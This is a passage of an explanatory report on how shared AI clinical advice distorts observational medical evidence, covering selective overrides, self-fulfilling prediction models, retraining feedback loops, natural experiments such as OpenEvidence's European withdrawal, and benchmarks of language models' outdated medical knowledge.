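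### Who still goes without the treatment

The formula holds if the AI settles a random share of the decisions about similar patients. In practice, doctors are more likely to override the advice when something about the patient worries them, and what worries them may not be in the records.

Suppose 10,000 patients look the same on paper, but half are frail and their records don't mention it. Doctors can give them a treatment that doesn't work, so with or without it, 20% of the frail patients and 5% of the others die. At first, doctors' habits vary in such a way that half of each group gets the treatment. Then an AI recommends it for everyone. Doctors follow the advice for 9,000 patients and override it for the other 1,000, 80% of whom are frail.

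| | Patients | Frail | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: treated | 5,000 | 2,500 | 625 | 12.5% |
| Habit: untreated | 5,000 | 2,500 | 625 | 12.5% |
| AI: treated | 9,000 | 4,200 | 1,080 | 12% |
| AI: untreated | 1,000 | 800 | 170 | 17% |

With the AI, the useless treatment appears to cut deaths by 29%. Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large in 10,000 patients, so the result would be statistically significant by the usual standard.

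This example slightly overstates the AI's effect, because it compares doctors who ignored frailty with doctors who took it into account. But the bias can grow even if doctors' judgement about frail patients stays the same. Suppose that before the AI arrived, every doctor already withheld the treatment from those 1,000 frail patients, and treated 5,000 of the other 9,000 purely out of habit. The death rates would have been 12% among the treated and 13% among the untreated. When the AI persuades doctors to treat the remaining 4,000, the gap widens from 1 point to 5, because the untreated group now contains only frail patients.

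A 5-point gap is also enough to hide real harm. If the treatment killed an extra 4 in every 100 patients who received it, 16% of treated patients would die, compared with 17% of untreated patients. The bias can also run the other way. If 80% of the overrides were for robust patients who seemed not to need the treatment, deaths would be 13% among the treated and 8% among the untreated. The useless treatment would then look dangerous, though this error might at least lead to a trial.

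### How the records could seem to confirm the advice

In the frailty example, a hospital that reviewed its own records would find that patients did better when doctors followed the AI. It might reasonably conclude that doctors should override the advice less often, which would leave researchers with even fewer untreated patients.

*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025), a paper about whether systems like chatbots could learn to choose treatments, offers a more optimistic view, that patients will detect poor treatment decisions because those decisions cause harm. This is plausible for a drug that makes people ill within hours, but much less so for a treatment that raises an already high risk of death by a few percentage points, since nobody can tell which of the deaths it caused. The heart rhythm drugs in the CAST trial more than doubled the death rate, and it took a comparison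 with a placebo to establish this.

Similar false confirmation can arise with prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of some outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy to spare them its side effects. The centre uses the tumour's growth rate to predict who will survive six months, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

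Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months when everyone had radiotherapy. After the change, survival stays at 60% in the slow group but falls to 25% in the fast group. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and a centre that checked only this would call the model a success. Comparing survival in the fast group before and after the change would reveal the harm, provided nothing else had changed.

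The mathematical results of van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic. When doctors start treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, an improvement in prediction is a sign of harm if they used to treat everyone and a sign of benefit if they used to treat no one. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates. One that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed anyone's outcome, so it was useless for choosing treatment.

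These results come from proofs and simulations, and the cancer centre is hypothetical. But in the simulations, some harmful models' predictions improved even without extreme treatment effects. So neither accurate predictions nor better outcomes among patients whose doctors followed AI advice would be good evidence that the advice works.

### A registry with few untreated patients

Guidelines have already produced data much like those in the example, without AI. Dondo, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *β-Blockers and Mortality After Acute Myocardial Infarction in Patients Without Heart Failure*, used the national heart attack registry for England and Wales to study 179,810 patients who left hospital between 2007 and 2013. Of those with no recorded reason to avoid beta-blockers, 94.8% had received them. That is almost exactly the propensity an AI would produce at s = 0.9, starting from an even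 split.

Within a year, 4.9% of patients on beta-blockers had died, compared with 11.2% of untreated patients. But the untreated patients were five years older on average, and 20.6% of them had asthma or chronic lung disease, compared with 7.8% of treated patients. They were also less likely to get other protective drugs. For example, 76.8% of them received statins, compared with 98.9% of treated patients.

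To make a fairer comparison, the researchers estimated each patient's propensity from 24 characteristics and dropped everyone outside 0.1 to 0.9. This removed 163,127 patients and left 16,683, or about 9%. In that group, adjusted survival time after a year was 0.07 months longer with the drugs (95% confidence interval, 0.60 months shorter to 0.75 months longer). The researchers also found no significant difference when they analysed all the patients.

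Nearly all of the nine in ten patients dropped from the analysis were presumably those whom doctors almost always treated, so the remaining 9% were not typical of people who have heart attacks. For the typical patient, the researchers had to rely either on the analysis of the full group, in which a small number of untreated patients count heavily, or on an instrument, how often each hospital prescribed the drugs that guidelines recommended. The instrument also gave a difference close to zero, but it covered aspirin, statins and other drugs as well as beta-blockers, so a hospital that prescribes all of them more often may keep patients alive through any one of them.

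The later trials mostly agree with the registry. In the pooled analyses that Jernberg reports, beta-blockers had no benefit at ejection fractions of 50% or above and some benefit at 40% to 49%. The registry study excluded patients for a weak heart only if their ejection fraction was below 30%, so it could include patients in the 40% to 49% range, and its finding of no average effect could easily have hidden a benefit for them.

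Dondo and colleagues called for a randomized trial as the necessary next step. One of them, Jernberg, was the senior author of REDUCE-AMI. In this case, a large registry with detailed records gave researchers useful information even though 95% of patients got the same treatment.

Doctors' choices probably vary little for many other treatments too. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* gives statins as an example, because the clinicians whose decisions are recorded often follow guidelines. In cancer care, a protocol may rule out a standard regimen for certain patients, and clinicians overwhelmingly follow it (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020, *Causal inference in absence of positivity*). Neither paper measures how common such low variation is.

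### What statistical methods can recover

At s = 0.99 in the first example, the propensity is 0.995, so under the usual weighting by 1/(1 − e') each untreated patient counts 200 times. Out of 1,000 patients, only five are untreated, and a single death among them puts the estimated death rate without treatment at 20%. Some researchers cap the largest weights (truncation), which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. Matsouaka and Zhou object that the choice of cap is arbitrary and leaves room for cherry-picking.

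Trimming means leaving out patients whose propensity is too close to 0 or 1. Dondo and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 0.9 is a common rule of thumb. Trimming makes the estimate more reliable for the patients who remain, but provides no estimate for the others. If the AI recommends a treatment for everyone and s exceeds 0.9, every patient's propensity is above 0.9, whatever doctors would have done without it, and trimming to this range leaves out every patient in the database.

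Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off by giving each treated patient a weight of 1 − e' and each untreated patient a weight of e', so no weight can exceed 1. Each type of patient then counts in proportion to e'(1 − e'). On average, a patient with a propensity of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with a propensity of 0.99. The method makes good use of the remaining overlap, and Matsouaka and Zhou prefer it, along with two similar sets of weights, when overlap is poor. However, the estimate mostly describes the patients on whom doctors still differ.

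Matsouaka and Zhou see this as an advantage. They argue that when doctors always treat a certain kind of patient the same way, there is usually a good clinical reason, and such patients would not be in a trial anyway. For example, asking how breastfeeding would affect infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed has no practical use. This argument is convincing when the uniformity comes from a real contraindication, but it is much weaker when doctors agree because they all consulted the same AI, since researchers would want to check that agreement. A patient whose propensity is now 0.99 might have been left untreated by half of all doctors a few years earlier.

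When doctors treat every patient of a certain kind, researchers must extrapolate from other patients to estimate the treatment's effect. Suppose that doctors differ over whether to treat patients up to the age of 75 but treat everyone older. At 75, 10% of untreated patients die. At 80, 12% of patients die, all of them treated. If a model fitted to younger patients predicts that 13% would die untreated at 80, the treatment seems to save one life per 100 patients. If the risk without treatment climbs faster after 75 than the model predicts, the treatment saves more, and if it levels off, the treatment may do harm. Researchers can't check which is right because the records include no untreated 80-year-olds. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call the assumption behind such predictions strong and unverifiable.

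They propose reporting bounds, meaning the range of effects compatible with the data and a stated assumption. If researchers assume only that a death rate lies between 0% and 100%, the effect on 80-year-olds could be anything from 88 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 12 more. That range is valid but too wide to be useful. If they assume that the untreated death rate changes by at most 1 percentage point per year of age, the rate at 80 must lie between 5% and 15%, and the effect between 3 fewer deaths per 100 and 7 more. If they also assume that risk does not fall with age, the range narrows to between 3 fewer and 2 more.

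Bounds of this kind can rule out a large benefit, which may be enough to justify a trial. They widen for patients further from the region of overlap. Their reliability depends on the assumed limit on how fast risk can change, but readers can vary that limit to see how the answer changes. Khan and colleagues found that their bounds were valid and informative in two tests on partly simulated data.

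It would also help if studies described which patients their results apply to. In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020) developed a method that does this with short rules based on characteristics such as age and diagnosis, like a trial's eligibility criteria. They point out that researchers can use records to evaluate a guideline only for patients whose doctors had some chance of following it. Similarly, if a new AI disagreed with the one most doctors use, its developers could not estimate from records how its advice would turn out for kinds of patients no doctor had treated that way.

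None of these methods corrects the bias in the frailty example, because everyone there has the same recorded characteristics and so the same propensity of 0.9. Any weighting, including overlap weighting, still compares death rates of 12% and 17%. Another kind of trimming, meant to reduce hidden bias, excludes the people whose treatment was most contrary to prediction. *Association of sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors with post-discharge outcomes*, a study of diabetes drugs in patients who had been in hospital with heart failure, used it because frailty could be a strong confounder. In the frailty example, all 1,000 overrides are equally contrary to prediction, so excluding them would leave no untreated patients.

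Researchers can sometimes detect hidden bias they cannot remove. Tjandra and colleagues suggest a negative control, which means running the same analysis on a treatment known to have no effect. If doctors also withhold a useless vitamin pill from frail patients, the pill will appear to save lives, and researchers will know not to trust the result for the drug.

### When new models learn from the altered records

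Developers often update a medical model by fitting it to recent data. If doctors were using the old model at the time, those data include its effects. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described this kind of feedback loop as a concern and reported that researchers had noted such loops in predictive policing but had not yet observed them in health care.

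Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, set out the mathematics. The first model, ρ₀, estimates the risk of an outcome Y for a patient with characteristics X:

ρ₀(X) ≈ E[Y | X]

Doctors then see the score and act on it. A second model fitted to the new data estimates something else:

ρ₁(X) ≈ E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

Here "do(ρ₀)" means that somebody calculated the first score and gave it to doctors. The new model therefore estimates risk for patients whose doctors are responding to the first score, and it will mislead doctors once that score is gone.

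One of their examples is a drug that increases the risk of emergency admission to hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises this risk from 10% to 20%. The first score reveals the danger, and doctors stop the drug for 80% of the patients taking it. The admission rate among all the patients who had been taking it then falls to 12%. A new model fitted to data on who was taking the drug at the start and who was later admitted will estimate the extra risk at 2 percentage points instead of 10. If the new score replaces the old one, doctors have little reason to stop the drug, admissions rise, and the danger shows up again in the next update.

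Liley and colleagues prove that the scores may never settle over a series of such updates. Even if every model fits its own data perfectly, the scores can end up alternating between two values. They settle if doctors respond only slightly to changes in the score and those responses have small effects. The researchers also show that a better fitting method can produce a model that performs worse in use.

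This type of feedback tends to counteract lock-in. It makes a successful precaution look unnecessary, as when widespread vaccination lowers the risk of flu and a naive analyst concludes that nobody needs the vaccine. Selective overriding in the frailty example instead makes a useless treatment look necessary. Models trained on altered records could therefore lead doctors to abandon good practices as well as keep bad ones.

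Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions, and general practitioners could already see version 3 when researchers built version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors may intervene in response to the old score and so change the data used to build the new one. It describes these effects as potential, so it is evidence that developers expect the problem, not of how large the problem is. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a score safely requires current data on patients whose care no score has influenced, which a health service could get by withholding the score for some patients.

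General advisers such as OpenEvidence are less directly exposed, because they draw on journals and guidelines rather than being fitted to hospital records. Feedback would have to come through published research. If a team published the comparison of 12% and 17%, a tool that searches the literature could cite that result to support the recommendation that had produced it. This would take years rather than months, and a randomized trial of the treatment would normally carry more weight in guidelines.

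Better records would help with both problems. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends that studies of AI advice specify how they analyse overrides and whether the advice alters future training data. Recording doctors' reasons only when they override the AI can replace one bias with another. If researchers in the frailty example excluded the overrides due to frailty, they would compare 200 robust untreated patients, of whom 5% died, with 9,000 treated patients, of whom 12% died. The useless treatment would now look harmful. To get the right answer, they would also need to know which of the 9,000 treated patients were frail.

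## Does AI remove natural experiments or create new ones?

An instrument, such as a doctor's prescribing habit, can avoid the bias that arises when doctors override an AI for patients whose frailty nobody recorded. But shared AI advice weakens doctors' habits as instruments faster than it reduces the number of untreated patients. It also creates new differences, such as those between hospitals that have a tool and hospitals still waiting for it.

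### How shared advice weakens doctors' habits

In the earlier example, some doctors gave a drug to 65% of their patients and others gave it to 35%. If an AI settles the same share s of decisions in both groups, the gap between them becomes

[(1 − s) × 0.65 + sπ] − [(1 − s) × 0.35 + sπ] = (1 − s) × 0.30

The recommendation, π, cancels out, so the gap shrinks whether the AI favours the drug or advises against it. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². The table compares this with the growth for a direct comparison of treated and untreated patients, starting from an even split. The last column gives the error in the estimated effect if the keener doctors' patients have three extra deaths per 1,000 for unrelated reasons.

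| Share settled by the AI (s) | Gap between doctors (points) | Growth in patients needed, using doctors' habits | Growth in patients needed, comparing patients directly | Error from three unrelated deaths per 1,000 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.165 | 25 | 1.4 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| 0.45 | 16.5 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 0.65 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 100 | 5.3 | 10 |

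The original comparison needed about 42,000 patients on each side. At s = 0.65 it would need about 343,000, and at s = 0.9 about 4.2 million. Even that many patients would not reduce the error in the last column.

The calculation assumes that both groups of doctors follow the AI equally often, but they may not. Suppose the AI recommends the drug, and its advice determines half of the decisions in one group and none in the other. If the keener doctors use it, they treat 82.5% of patients and the gap widens to 47.5 points, whereas if the reluctant doctors use it, they treat 67.5% and the gap almost disappears.

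### Comparing users with non-users

Uneven adoption can therefore create a new instrument. If non-users treat 50% of patients and users treat 90%, the gap is 40 points, which is larger than the original gap between doctors. The gap disappears once every doctor uses the tool, and the comparison becomes less precise before then as the number of non-users shrinks. When 95% of doctors use the tool, researchers would need about five times as many patients for the same precision as when half do.

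The size of the gap also depends on what doctors did before. If the AI settles a share s₁ of decisions among doctors who have it and s₀ among the others, and both groups would otherwise treat patients with propensity e, the gap is

(s₁ − s₀)(π − e)

With s₁ = 0.8, s₀ = 0, π = 1 and e = 0.5, this gives the 40-point gap. For a treatment that 90% of patients already received, the gap is only 8 points, and researchers would need about 25 times as many patients. AI advice that agrees with a standard practice hardly changes what doctors do, so access to the AI provides little information about whether that practice works. Advice against the practice would produce a gap of 72 points.

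Users also differ from non-users in ways that matter to patients. OpenEvidence's American users are disproportionately recent graduates and non-surgical specialists, who may see different patients and have learned different habits. Doctors who look things up more often may be more careful in general. Researchers can adjust for specialty and age, but probably not for how careful a doctor is.

Even if doctors were given the tool at random, it would affect more than one treatment. A doctor with an AI adviser may order different tests, correct a dose and stop an unrelated drug, so a difference in deaths could come from any of these changes. Patients might also take a drug more consistently after hearing that an AI recommended it.

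Another difficulty is that access to an AI can change decisions in opposite directions, leaving the overall rate almost unchanged. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a Wisconsin judge received an algorithm's bail recommendations in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendations and 25.6% with them, so access to the algorithm looks useless as an instrument. But the paper's figures also imply that seeing the recommendation raised the rate of cash bail from 43% to 52% when the algorithm favoured it, and lowered the rate from 15% to 11% when the algorithm favoured release without payment. To use access to a medical AI as an instrument, researchers would need to know what it would have recommended for the patients of doctors who didn't have it.

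### Access that starts or stops

A cleaner comparison uses doctors who did not choose whether they had access to the AI. Hospitals often introduce software one ward at a time, which can provide such a comparison. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* is a protocol that deliberately staggers the introduction of an AI warning system across six units of an American hospital. It uses a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts without the system and the units switch to it in turn. Each unit's results before the switch help to account for its usual patients and staff, and results from units still waiting help to account for changes over time.

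OpenEvidence may soon provide a much larger example. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company offered free deployment across whole hospital systems. The offer is open to every American health system and practice, and the software works with any record system, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). Hospitals will presumably connect at different times. But many of their doctors already use the service, so connecting it might raise s from, say, 10% to 30% rather than from zero. That would produce a gap of only 10 points for a treatment on which doctors are evenly split.

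Outages are probably too short to be very useful as natural experiments, although they usually stop access at moments that have nothing to do with patients' health and will still happen when every doctor uses AI. Pingoru's *OpenEvidence incident* (2026) lists one that lasted eight minutes on 9 April. Even at the higher rate of use in June, American clinicians would have asked about 5,000 questions in that time, on a vast range of subjects. Many clinicians could have waited or asked a different chatbot. A failure lasting several hours might reveal something about emergency decisions, but if it also disabled patients' records, other parts of their care would suffer too.

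### The withdrawal from Europe

OpenEvidence's withdrawal from the European Union and the United Kingdom stopped access for much longer. The news site HIStalk reported the withdrawal on 28 April 2026, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. In El Español's *La principal IA de ayuda clínica se apaga en la UE* (1 May 2026), a Spanish hospital specialist says he found the service gone earlier that week while teaching other doctors about AI.

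The company's notice cited regulatory uncertainty. Di Bello and Angioni (2026) caution in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence* that the reports available by 10 May were mostly second-hand and did not prove that the EU's AI Act was the cause. For a natural experiment, the exact legal reason matters less than whether that reason was unrelated to patients' health, and it seems to have been unrelated.

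Later reports conflict about where the service was available. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenEvidence partner to bring medical AI worldwide*, a Reuters story from September, describes it as free to clinicians in the United States and Europe. Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ valued at $15 billion*, from about the same time, lists the United States and Canada instead. In October, Realtid still described the company as having withdrawn from the EU and the UK. The Reuters story's mention of Europe is probably a mistake, unless it meant countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland.

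Researchers could compare how treatment changed after April in the affected countries with how it changed where the service remained. But several things would confound or weaken the comparison:

- **Other tools.** El Español reports that some users moved to alternatives, though the general feeling was that these did not fill the gap.
- **Light use.** Juan Torres Macho, who heads internal medicine at a Madrid hospital, told El Español that he had used the service for students' difficult questions and literature searches, and only occasionally for a real case.
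- **Remembered advice.** A doctor who learned from the AI to prescribe a drug will probably go on prescribing it without the AI.
- **Other changes.** New guidelines, drug prices and hospital budgets could alter treatment in one country and not in another during the same months.

Suppose, generously, that the withdrawal reversed 1.1% of all treatment decisions, the share in the earlier hypothetical estimate for the United States. For a treatment on which doctors were evenly split, the propensity would change by about half a percentage point, too little for any realistic amount of data to reveal the effect on deaths. The withdrawal is better suited to testing whether shared advice makes doctors' decisions more alike. If it does, European doctors' decisions on questions they often put to OpenEvidence should have become more varied after April.

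The service is also expanding, and the Reuters story describes a specialized version for about 100 low- and middle-income countries, including Uganda, Haiti and Mongolia. If it reaches clinics at different times, researchers could compare clinics that have it with those that don't yet, but many may lack electronic records of patients' outcomes. The company also plans to adapt the tool to local conditions, so countries might differ in the advice patients receive as well as in when they start receiving it.

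### Thresholds and regression discontinuity

Many clinical decisions depend on a score, and patients just above the cut-off differ little from patients just below it. Regression discontinuity compares these two groups. In *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes*, older people answered the GDS-15, a 15-question test for depression, and the researchers contacted the general practitioner of anyone who scored 10 or more. People who score 10 are probably only slightly more depressed than people who score 9, so a marked difference in how the two groups' depression changed over the next six months would suggest that contacting the doctor had an effect.

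The method requires that nobody manipulates the scores, as an assessor might by raising a worrying patient's score from 9 to 10, and that nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off. In this study, no other intervention depended on the score. The design was "sharp" because the researchers contacted the doctors of 51 of the 52 people who reached the cut-off. In a "fuzzy" design, reaching the cut-off only makes treatment more likely, so researchers divide the jump in outcomes by the jump in treatment, as with any instrument.

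AI tools that calculate risk scores often have thresholds like this. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied one at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, software calculated each patient's risk of getting worse, on a scale from 0 to 100. At 65, it alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist. Among patients near the threshold, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests (95% confidence interval, 0.8 to 20.1). The researchers found no similar change at 65 in data from before the system was switched on or from wards without it.

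Only 963 of the 9,938 patients had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold, so the interval is wide. When the researchers included patients more than 9 points away, the interval extended to zero. They found no clear difference in deaths. Calls and transfers are partly staff decisions, so some of the fall might have occurred because a doctor already at the bedside saw no need to call the emergency team. The study tested the alert, meeting and checklist as a package, so it can't show which treatment helped, if any did.

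Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend the method to algorithms that use many characteristics at once. If an algorithm's recommendation depends only on recorded inputs, patients with nearly identical inputs who receive different recommendations form a natural experiment. Researchers can find these patients by slightly altering each patient's inputs many times and running the algorithm on each version. If the recommendation never changes, researchers can't use that patient's data to estimate the treatment's effect with this method.

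One test of the approach used a rule that decided which American hospitals received pandemic relief money. An ordinary analysis suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. A comparison of similar hospitals that the rule treated differently showed no increase, or even a small decrease.

To apply this to a chatbot, researchers would need the exact questions doctors typed and a working copy of the model that answered them. If a doctor types that a patient looks frail and researchers have only a medical record that doesn't mention it, the recommendation may depend on frailty without the researchers knowing. With the full question, they could also use the inconsistency that Landon and colleagues found in some AI tools. When a doctor asks such a tool once, chance decides which advice she gets, much as it decides which treatment a patient gets in a randomized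 trial. This source of information would disappear if models became fully consistent.

### When the advice changes

A date can also serve as the cut-off. *Impact of zero-markup consumable policy and national procurement of orthopedic spinal devices*, a study of purchasing reforms in China, compared patients discharged just before and just after a reform. Researchers could do the same with a model update that reverses a recommendation. If the AI determines a share s of decisions, the reversal changes the propensity by s (65 percentage points at s = 0.65), whatever doctors would have done by themselves. This instrument therefore gets stronger as adoption rises.

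An update to an AI tool is most useful to researchers when it changes the advice on one treatment for no medical reason, for example because a retrained model happens to recommend a different drug. Researchers could then use treatments on which the advice stayed the same to see what else changed that month. An update prompted by a new trial or guideline is less useful, because doctors would also have heard that news elsewhere. Updates that apply to every answer are also harder to study. In July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026) introduced EvidenceGrade, which displays the strength of the evidence cited in each answer. The date is clear, but the change could affect every treatment at once, so there may be no unaffected treatments to use as a comparison.

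Hospitals that switch vendors at different times would provide a stronger comparison than a single update, because some would keep the old advice while others received the new. The comparison works only where the two products give different advice. A hospital might also switch vendors during a wider reorganization that affects patients in other ways.

No published study appears to have used an AI outage, model update or change of vendor to estimate a treatment's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite several studies that used algorithmic thresholds or staggered introductions, but those studies evaluate algorithms or the decisions people make with them. Stanford's study likewise evaluated a warning system rather than a drug or an operation.

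### Which comparisons would remain

An instrumental variable is informative only about patients whose treatment it changes, so the treatments researchers could study would depend on which sources of variation in treatment remained once clinicians used AI advice.

| Source of difference | If every doctor used AI | What it could inform about |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own habits | Weaker by a factor of 1 − s | Treatments on which doctors still differ |
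| Uneven or staggered access | Gone | Treatments where the advice departs from usual practice |
| Outages | Still there, but brief | Urgent decisions |
| Model updates | Stronger as s rises | Treatments whose recommendation changes |
| Different vendors | Still there if several compete | Treatments on which their products disagree |
| Thresholds | Stronger as s rises | Patients close to a cut-off |
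| Inconsistent answers | Still there while models remain inconsistent | Close decisions |

Thresholds look like the most promising source of natural experiments, because they are common and don't depend on anyone being slow to adopt AI. If a tool recommended tonsillectomy only after a certain number of throat infections in a year, researchers could compare children just above and just below that number to learn whether the operation helps them. They would learn little about children with severe disease, but earlier doctors made their mistakes in the mild cases.

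None of these AI-made differences would help researchers study a treatment that every tool always recommends to everyone with the condition. The tools would have no cut-off, vendors would not disagree, and the advice would not be reversed until somebody had found a reason to doubt the treatment. Staggered access to the tools would barely change how many patients received it. Routine beta-blockers after a heart attack came close to being such a treatment in England and Wales. To study one, researchers would depend on the few doctors who still didn't follow the advice, or on a trial.

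## Do AI tools keep up when a treatment is overturned?

A trial that overturns a standard treatment helps patients only if doctors hear about it and change what they do. An AI adviser could fail patients by continuing to recommend the treatment after the trial, or by recommending one that nobody has properly tested. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) make a similar distinction between contradicted and unproven practices in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*.

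Better access to published research can fix outdated advice, but it doesn't help when the necessary research hasn't been done. An AI that searched the medical journals in 1990 would have found the CAST results and could have warned doctors about encainide and flecainide. The same search in 1985 would have found no trial that revealed the danger, because nobody had run one yet.

### How quickly do doctors stop?

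Doctors can be very slow to abandon a treatment, so an AI tool could be out of date and still improve on their practice. One example is tight glucose control, in which intensive-care staff use insulin to keep patients' blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL. A single-centre trial in 2001 suggested that this saved lives. In March 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that it increased deaths.

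*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the 2001 trial, 17.2% of admissions had blood sugar in the tight range. That share then grew by a relative 1.7% every three months, which would have brought it to roughly 25% by 2009. It did not change in the nearly four years after NICE-SUGAR. However, low blood sugar, a known danger of the treatment, immediately became 22.4% less common, so some doctors may have become more careful. The share is also an imperfect measure of the treatment's use, since some patients' blood sugar stays in the tight range without insulin.

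Intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand had almost no tight blood sugar control to abandon. Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, found that none of 49 units there practised it in the two years before NICE-SUGAR or the two years after. Patients in these units had about the same blood sugar as the trial's comparison group. NICE-SUGAR recruited its patients in those two countries and Canada. If a shared AI had persuaded the units to adopt tight control in 2002, the trial might have been harder to run.

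Doctors cut back sooner on drugs that treat anaemia in chronic kidney disease. In October 2009 the TREAT trial found that using one of them, darbepoetin, to reach a high haemoglobin level increased strokes without reducing deaths. Vu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uptake of evidence by physicians*, examined American insurance claims and found that use of these drugs was already falling before the trial, after earlier studies had raised concerns. Darbepoetin use did not drop immediately after TREAT in any of three insurance groups, but it dropped in all three, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its safety warning 20 months later. Use of a similar drug, epoetin, started to fall faster after the trial.

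Guidelines take time to change too. According to *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, German cancer guidelines took an average of 1.7 years to recommend a new treatment after a phase III trial, the kind that usually precedes approval, was published. That figure doesn't cover treatments that guidelines dropped. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* cites an older review of 17 American guidelines, which estimated that about half were out of date after 5.8 years. Some people put the gap between trials and practice at 17 years, but Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) have only recently published a plan for checking that number, *Does It Really Take 17 Years*.

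### What models remember

Three teams have tested whether language models know that medical advice has changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) draws on reviews from Cochrane, which updates its systematic reviews as new studies appear. The team used a language model to turn 16,501 review abstracts into questions, each with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. For 512 of the questions, the verdict had changed between versions of the review. For example, the verdict on long-term antibiotics to prevent urinary infections in children went from not enough information in 2011 to supported in 2019.

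The researchers put the questions to eight models, none of which could search for answers. Six were general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral 24B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 13B) and two were medical ones (PMC-LLaMA 13B and BioMistral 7B). On the 512 changed questions, the eight models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of answers.

This result is less alarming than it looks, because a model that guessed at random among three verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, mostly by small margins, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new ones better. Most of the changes also weren't reversals. The totals for each verdict imply that 397 of the 512 changes were to or from "not enough information" and only 115 were between supported and refuted.

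The full set of questions provides better evidence of a lag. Average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year, although the models' training data extended into 2023. Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data and found more mentions of older reviews than of recent ones. Older findings have had more time to spread across the internet, so a model may learn them more firmly than the findings that replaced them.

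In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same decline with guidelines. They used language models to compare successive guidelines from the same organization and extract 721 changes. They turned each change into a multiple-choice question whose options were the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff.

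GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the old one 15.1% and one of the two wrong answers 2.9%. GPT-4.1 had similar results, while a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the old recommendation 27.1% of the time. GPT-5 chose the old recommendation about five times as often as the two wrong answers combined, so its mistakes don't look like random guesses. But old recommendations may be more plausible than answers written to be wrong, because they were once official advice. The questions also gave the guideline's organization and year, which doctors' questions would often leave out.

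Guan and colleagues also asked models whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers changed at about the right date in only 3.6% of cases. A doctor using a model like this might get the current recommendation but no warning that it had changed the year before.

Few of the 721 changes are likely to be reversals. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* covers 129 guidelines from 1990 to 2019 and reports only 11 cases in which a society advised against a practice it had previously recommended, without recommending a replacement. A more direct test would be to ask AI tools about the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues listed.

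In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *First, do NOHARM*, tested whether models would reject bad advice. They took 195 recommendations from guidelines on diabetes and HIV-related care and wrote a version of each that contradicted the original, for example by changing the drug or a diagnostic threshold. They placed both versions in 11 kinds of patient story, which produced 4,290 scenarios.

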